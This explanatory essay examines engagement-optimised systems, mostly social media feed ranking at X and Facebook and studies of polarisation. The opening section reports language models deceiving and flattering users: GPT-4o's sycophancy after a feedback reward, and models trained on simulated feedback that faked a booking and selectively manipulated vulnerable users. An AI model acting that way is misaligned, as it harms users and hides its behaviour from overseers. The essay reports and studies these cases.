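OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

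OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial offered little protection against sycophancy because it shared the first proxy's weakness, which is that people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a flattering model.

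In late 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to do whatever earned approval. Some encouraged users' harmful habits, and some claimed to have made a booking when the booking system had failed.

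When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Average ratings would not reveal this, and spot checks might not either, because a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with one of these users. This is a good reason to measure harm among the people most likely to suffer it as well as across all users.

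In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had language models compete to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, which chose between rival versions. They trained the models further on the audience's choices, then checked what else had changed in the messages.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | What increased alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
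| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The false claims came with training on whatever won, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, can still leave it fairly uncommon if it was rare to begin with.

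Both of these studies used language models to play the users. This makes the studies inexpensive to run, but a simulated voter may be easier to fool than a real one, and it cannot learn from a broken promise or stop following someone who has lied. The GPT-4o episode involved real people and suggests that the basic problem also occurs outside simulations. But it was a single product update that made several changes at once, and it does not measure how much approval or engagement a system gains by misleading people.

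## How does a social media feed turn engagement into a ranking?

Each time someone opens the app, a feed has to rank thousands of posts before that person has reacted to any of them, so it relies on predictions of how they will react. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

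In May 2026 X (2026) published a guide to the code. Leaving out some details, the process goes like this:

1. The software gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, one model turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
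3. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, sharing it or blocking its author.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.
5. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

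Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) puts the number of candidate posts at about 1,700 in the code that X released in 2025. In JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger who used AI to read the August 2026 version found a few thousand, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 appear in the feed. The other 15 are spares in case the last check removes any posts.

The sum in the fourth step is

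score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

where P₁ is the probability that this user takes the first action on this post, w₁ is the weight on that action, and so on. Actions that suggest annoyance, such as muting or reporting, have negative weights. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, calls this a standard design that most major platforms use.

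The formula has no term for whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it. Either affects the score only if it changes what the user is likely to do.

### How much is a reply worth?

Twitter published its weights in 2023, which Narayanan says no major platform had done before. The list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* includes these:

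| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Liking the post | 0.5 |
| Retweeting it | 1 |
| Clicking through to a profile | 12 |
| Replying | 13.5 |
| Replying, with the post's author then joining in | 75 |

Twitter had already changed its list of weights once by then. A reply originally had a weight of 27, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

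Suppose a user's feed has two candidates. One is a friend's photo of her allotment, and the model gives the user a 20% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. The other is a stranger's complaint that allotment holders are stealing public land. The user has only a 5% chance of liking that, but also a 5% chance of replying, probably to argue. If we ignore all other actions, the scores are:

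| Weights | Friend's photo | Stranger's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.235 | 0.700 |
| X, August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.150 | 0.275 |
| X, August 2026, with its boost for friends' posts | 0.300 | 0.275 |

The photo is four times as likely to get a like, but under the 2023 weights the complaint scores about three times as high. If the weight for a like stays at 0.5, the complaint ranks first whenever the weight for a reply is above about 1.9.

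The formula gives a grateful reply the same weight as an insulting one. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) and that the company had known this. His post, which appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), described a fix from the month before, a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. According to JOPR, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. This makes the weight four times as large, which is enough to put the allotment photo narrowly ahead. X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which would widen the gap.

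The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take the action, and does not count reports or likes that the post has already received. People who concluded after the August release that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, were misreading the weights. If the user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the stranger's complaint, its score would fall by 0.234, from 0.275 to 0.041. According to a comment the blogger found in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the total. Posts with an unusually large share of replies do well, but the weight of 5 on replies does not mean that X considers a reply ten times as good as a like.

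### How far have learned models taken over?

According to Social Media Today, X's owner, Elon Musk, has described the algorithm as "purely AI". X claims in its guide that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". A feature is a piece of information that goes into a model, such as how often a user has replied to a certain author. Engineers used to choose and calculate many features by hand. X's current model, whose design comes from the language model Grok, instead learns directly from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

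The weights are separate from the model and apply to its output. X left them out of the code it published in January 2026. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued then that the feed's preferences no longer appeared in the code because they had moved into the model. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added a file of working weights on 13 August. JOPR's blogger found about 60 of them, including a weight of 20 for copying a post's link, and several fixed rules that adjust the total score. Under one rule, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%.

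So the model estimates what each user will do, and people at X still decide how much each action counts. But Wiedemann's concern is still reasonable. A model trained on millions of past replies may have learned that insults attract replies, and nobody would find this in a list of weights.

In 2023, Twitter's formula did not appear to use dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling. Narayanan was pleased, because people pause on trashy posts that they would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights do include dwelling, at 0.004 for each second of a user's predicted time on a post.

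Outsiders still cannot check much of the system. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts they could inspect least determined most of the filtering and ranking. The 2026 releases added a good deal, including a small trained model that anyone can run, but outsiders cannot confirm that X uses the published code. Published weights also go out of date. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study from September, used a reply weight of 13.5 a month after X had published a weight of 5.

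### From clicks to watch time to surveys

Platforms have changed what they measure several times, usually because the previous measure had an obvious fault. Early recommender systems often predicted clicks, which rewarded sensational headlines on poor articles. According to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021), companies including Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Time on the page was also a crude test of quality, so most large platforms then trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

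YouTube first favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and uploaders learned to use misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, since people soon leave a video that disappoints them. But someone can watch for hours and regret it, so YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Because few people answer these surveys, a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would have given.

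Stray and colleagues warn that a new measure can replace one problem with another that is harder to quantify. In their example, switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Addiction is harder to detect because people leave clickbait quickly, while those who cannot stop watching look the same in the data as satisfied viewers.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

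In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. The change was partly a reaction to using time spent as a measure. Users were spending a growing share of their visits watching video, and Zuckerberg said research had found such passive viewing worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

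Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that internal documents showed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and Facebook feared that people might eventually stop using it.

The new measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that multiplication, the stranger's complaint about allotments would score 1.55 and the friend's photo 0.5, so the complaint would rank higher unless the multiplier for friends was more than about three times the one for strangers.

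To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to a document that KVIA described. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. That finding is a good argument for the multipliers, but a weaker one for making a comment worth 30 times as much as a like.

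In 2017, Facebook gave every reaction emoji, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. An employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. Facebook cut the weight of reactions to 1.5 times that of a like in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and later cut the angry face's weight to zero.

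A ranking compares one post with another, and 1,000 "angry" reactions earned a post as many points as 5,000 likes. Angry reactions could therefore raise individual posts in the ranking, even though "love" did far more to promote posts overall. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objected to the coverage because of that overall effect, pointing out that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry".

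The 2018 change was a success by Facebook's own measures. Tests that August showed that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one internal memo, users also valued posts from close connections more than those from distant acquaintances. Yet many users surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse, and staff warned that discussion on the platform was getting angrier.

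Researchers at Facebook blamed reshares in particular, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. The software ranked posts higher if it predicted they would get more comments and shares later, as people passed them on, a measure Facebook called downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to start arguments among people they had never met.

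### The company also optimises

The ranking software looks for the posts with the highest scores. The company usually uses A/B tests to find the version of that software that does best on the company's own measures. It gives a new version to a random group of users, leaves the others with the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. Stray and colleagues describe how companies track a measure this way and prefer to launch changes that improve it.

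Small effects add up. Suppose a platform launches 100 changes in a year, each of which raises comments by 0.2% and causes a 0.1% drop in something the platform does not measure. By the end of the year, comments are up 22% and the unmeasured quantity is down almost 10%, though no single test would have caused much concern. This can happen without anyone intending it or understanding why any of the changes worked.

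Facebook could also reject a change because of its effect on the company's measure of meaningful social interactions (MSI). In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing the boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In a memo on the meeting, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

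Facebook did make exceptions. In the spring of 2020 it reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. In 2021 it began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company could evidently depart from its measure, but in these cases it did so one subject at a time, and more than two years after the change.

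### Creators and the top of the feed

A/B tests are poor at detecting how creators respond to a change, because the same creators usually post to both groups. Creators have good reason to respond if a higher position brings them more attention. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by showing 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, ten at a time, and asking them to choose one to three they wanted to read more about. Different people saw the same posts in different positions.

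Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%. A post with a 20% chance at the top, for instance, would have about a 13% chance lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices and did not rate the higher posts as more relevant, trustworthy or well made. The effect may be larger in a real feed, where many people stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts. Position also complicates the data platforms learn from, because a post at the top gets some of its engagement just from being there.

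Creators do seem to adapt. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gurjar and others, who found that users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that had brought them attention.

After Facebook's 2018 change, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts struggled to get noticed.

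Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that although they tried to avoid them, "you use what works". None of these accounts is neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own tone. But the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and the parties were admitting to unflattering behaviour.

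## Does engagement ranking show people what they want to see?

Political parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they posted harsh attacks because users responded to them. A platform could reasonably reply that it was therefore giving people what they wanted. Whether that is true depends on whether we go by stated preferences, which are what people say they want, or revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences.

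### The case for trusting what people do

Economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Watching a video takes more time than ticking a box on a survey. People who scroll past foreign news may still tell a survey that they want more of it, because it makes them sound serious or because they guess that the researcher hopes to hear it.

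In Twitter's own randomised tests, users spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, which also seems to count in favour of ranking. People sometimes seek out the material that critics blame on recommendation software. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites, although many observers had suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there.

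This defence assumes that people mostly act on what they want and that they can choose the option they would like best, but both assumptions can be wrong.

### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of people who are torn between impulse and reflection, using the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

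In the model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to impulse and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the user considers whether to leave. While the user is interested, each item is worth *v* on average, as judged on reflection. After each item, the user stays interested with probability *q*. Once the user loses interest, further items are worth nothing. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

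A visit therefore has two parts, the items the user is glad to have seen and the extra ones that impulse adds at the end. The expected number of items, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term adds to the time spent but subtracts from the benefit. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9.

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
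| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

If a platform made its content more moreish, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, engagement would climb steadily until users suddenly quit. Engagement is highest when the user gets no net benefit. But the platform could also lengthen visits by making content that stays interesting. Raising *q* to 0.95 and leaving *p* at 0 gives visits of 20 items with a benefit of 20. So the length of a visit of about 20 items doesn't show whether it was worth a great deal or almost nothing.

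Gripping content is often better content too. If *v* rises from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the benefit grows from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 when visits are 12 items long, then falls to zero when they reach almost 30. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until visits reach 12 items.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it misreads their behaviour, so changing how it makes money would not be enough to fix the problem. However, nobody has measured *p* in a real feed. The model also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth and stay away if the value is negative. On average, its users can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of a platform but never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. Real users may predict the value of a visit less accurately.

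### What a click leaves out

Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control, because clicks don't show how much people enjoyed what they clicked on. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. A platform repeatedly offers a user two items, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everybody else. If one user in 100 is an enthusiast, a niche item is worth 99 to them.

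When enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always offering two popular items, so it never discovers who the enthusiasts are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type and switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest they are not an enthusiast.

How much engagement a platform loses under the mixed policy depends on how far ahead it looks. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' average benefit by 53.4%. If each round counts 10% less, the figures are 1.2% and 51.1%. If only the present round counts, they are 10.6% and 29.3%.

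The loss is small because the experiment is short. About 76% of ordinary users pick something in a mixed round, compared with 84% when both items are popular. Most ordinary users get popular items again after a single mixed round, while the enthusiasts keep getting what they love.

These percentages apply to a hypothetical audience in which enthusiasts are extremely rare and their enjoyment is correspondingly large. Nearly all of the average gain therefore goes to a handful of people, while everyone else loses slightly. In simulations with less extreme tastes, the advantage appeared in only some settings. Still, the model shows that a platform could be giving up a lot of its users' enjoyment for a tiny gain in engagement, and that it could not tell this from its engagement figures.

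### Asking Twitter's users

Milli and colleagues ran the most direct test on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison.

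Participants then judged all the tweets, about 20 each, in random order. They rated the emotions in each one and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it affected their view of each side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

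| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers of the engagement feed also felt slightly happier (+0.12), so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general, not just angry ones. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and got similar results when the language model GPT-4, instead of the participants, judged the tweets' content.

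The bottom row is the most relevant to the defence. Over all tweets, people preferred the engagement feed to the chronological one, which supports Twitter's case. But the margin was only 0.06, a small improvement for so much prediction, since a chronological feed doesn't predict what people would like. For political tweets, the engagement ranking did worse than the chronological feed.

The researchers built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

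Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted had the awkward side effect of showing them fewer tweets from the other side, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. The feed was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People apparently dislike hostility mainly when they are its target. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. A platform that did this would be adding its own judgement to what users had asked for.

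There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to include. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and rating 20 tweets in a survey differs from scrolling through a feed. They reported their feelings about the other side straight after reading each tweet, so the audit cannot show whether the ranking has a lasting effect on anyone's politics.

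### Following, liking and arguing

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the ranking might favour posts that people do not want. The researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. They then used a language model to label which of these values each post in the users' feeds expressed.

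The researchers compared rankings of the values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.30 between users' own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between users' values and those that X's ranking favoured when it selected from these posts. Although people had chosen accounts that suited them, the ranking tended to select the posts that suited them less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the Republican figure was slightly positive.

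Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies had almost no correlation with their values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), probably because people often reply to posts they object to. X gave replies much more weight than likes, so it may have shown users who argued with a post more posts like it.

This would explain the result, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on users' own behaviour covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 7% of such actions were replies, which would be roughly 65. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read, since someone who cares about kindness may want to know about cruelty.

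### Designing a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 a version of the question of what people would choose if they could arrange the feed themselves.

Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to posts from reliable sources, even though they had engaged about equally with posts from reliable and unreliable sources.

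In an interview, each participant arranged a feed from 15 real Facebook posts, leaving out any they thought unsuitable. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants tended to rank the most engaging posts low or leave them out.

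The study's design made this result likely. The researchers had screened out four people who showed no gap between their coins and their clicks, because they wanted to learn how people understood the gap, not whether it existed. Participants also arranged a feed for a fictional young person they had picked, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, rather than for themselves. They first discussed what values should guide that person's feed, which encourages people to choose what would be good for someone. Finally, the engagement feed was the same for everyone, whereas real platforms tailor theirs to each user.

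Four participants ended up with something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources to trust, which is a problem for any system that relies on users' judgement of quality.

Participants' feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, and several people said they wanted to show both sides. Milli and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies used different samples and posts, but one plausible reason for the difference is that people care more about balance when someone else will read the feed.

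### Using a product you wish did not exist

What people say in surveys and interviews may not match what they would choose with money at stake. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment using real payments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would then set a random offer, and a student selected for the study would get it only if it was at least as high as the amount they had asked for. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss out on an offer they would have been happy to accept.

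The researchers asked about three situations. In the first, only the student would leave. In the second, the other participating students at the same university had also been asked to leave for payment. In the third, the student chose whether all of them, including the student, would leave together, and could offer to pay for it.

| Average value that users put on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
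| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Compared with leaving after others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The first row is the usual measure of a product's value to its users, and by that measure both apps look valuable. The last row has the opposite sign. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave the app.

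The two answers are consistent. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to students, then on average using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$24, and giving it up alone is worth −$79, which is $55 less. A student who can decide only for herself is therefore right to keep the app. Her choice shows that using TikTok is better for her than being left out, but it does not show that she would prefer a world without it, because that was not one of her options. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Unlike the crisps example, it does not require a lapse of self-control.

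In their later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wanted everyone to leave. It was the main reason for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Students who did not use the apps were also willing to pay to remove them, which suggests that the apps harm people who stay away. A general dislike of technology does not seem to explain the results, because the same method gave map apps a large positive value, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without map apps.

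The exact amounts are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and people fond of an app may be less willing to join a study about giving it up. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance that the mass deactivation would go ahead at only about 45%, though those who thought it more likely valued the app even less. The average amount for Instagram is also fairly close to zero.

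The experiment compared having a platform with not having one, so it does not show that engagement ranking creates the trap. Students might feel just as left out if they weren't on an Instagram with a chronological feed. But the experiment does undermine the inference that people benefit from what they use heavily, which the defence of engagement ranking relies on. It also points to a risk in choosing new features by how much they increase use, since a company can increase use by making an app better or by making it more unpleasant to be without. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles. This may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to own one, without making the phone any better.

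## Does engagement ranking make politics more hostile?

If feeds make voters more hostile, the harm also reaches people who never use social media, because they live with the results of elections too. Showing that this happens requires evidence for three claims, each less well supported than the one before: ranking shows people more hostile material than they would otherwise see, that material changes how they feel, and the changes in individual users add up to a change in society.

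Most of the studies measure hostility as affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters, not disagreement about policy. A common test is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

### What ranking shows people

Milli and colleagues found more anger and more attacks on opponents in Twitter's ranked political tweets than in chronological ones. Facebook's ranking seems to have had more mixed effects, promoting uncivil content but holding back untrustworthy sources. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on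 Facebook, this cut the uncivil content users saw by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

X's ranking changed whose posts people saw. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), several hundred users installed a browser extension in the summer of 2023 that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and their chronological feeds. The average post had about 13,000 likes in the ranked feed and 2,800 in the chronological one. In the ranked feed, posts from news organisations were 58% less common, while posts from political activists were 27% more common and those from entertainment accounts also increased. Conservative posts were about 20% more common, and liberal posts were 3% more common. The researchers classified posts by their politics and type of author, so these figures do not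 show whether the ranked posts were ruder.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds and ran the experiment from 24 September to 23 December, with more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in these users' affective polarisation, political knowledge or how far apart they were on policy.

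Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. The 23,000 users saw much less political news but did not become less polarised (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, without measurably affecting any of eight political attitudes.

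In the most recent experiment, reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but roughly 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% saw from pages and groups. The researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months, which cut exposure by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed, including polarisation. This was true even for the heaviest consumers, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

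Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls this good science but warns against reading too much into it. He explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It is not very surprising that such a small change failed to shift attitudes formed over decades.

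The experiments on chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources found no significant change in affective polarisation, but they could not rule out a small effect. The economist Cunningham (2023) calculated that they could rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a tight limit by the standards of social science.

### Was it a normal Facebook?

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break glass" measures. Most of the details are still secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook lowered the ranking of low-quality news publishers, people who repeatedly posted false content, and posts with keywords about voter fraud. It also demoted posts that might be hate speech or incitement,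 and demoted them further when its software rated this as more likely.

These measures changed the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They also noted that platforms do not have to announce such changes, so a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching.

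The original researchers stood by their process and results. They said they had already warned that the findings were more complicated than Meta suggested, and they had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

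The objection weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but does not overturn it. In the original experiment, the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole three months, that share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's without them. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge in false stories after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

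The measures are a less convincing explanation for the lack of change in attitudes. According to Cunningham, people answered the surveys about six weeks into the experiment on average, only a few days after the election. Much of what they had seen by then came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues detected. However, Cunningham also notes that Facebook had reduced partisan content before the experiment began, so the starting point may already have been unusually calm.

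### Moving hostile posts up or down

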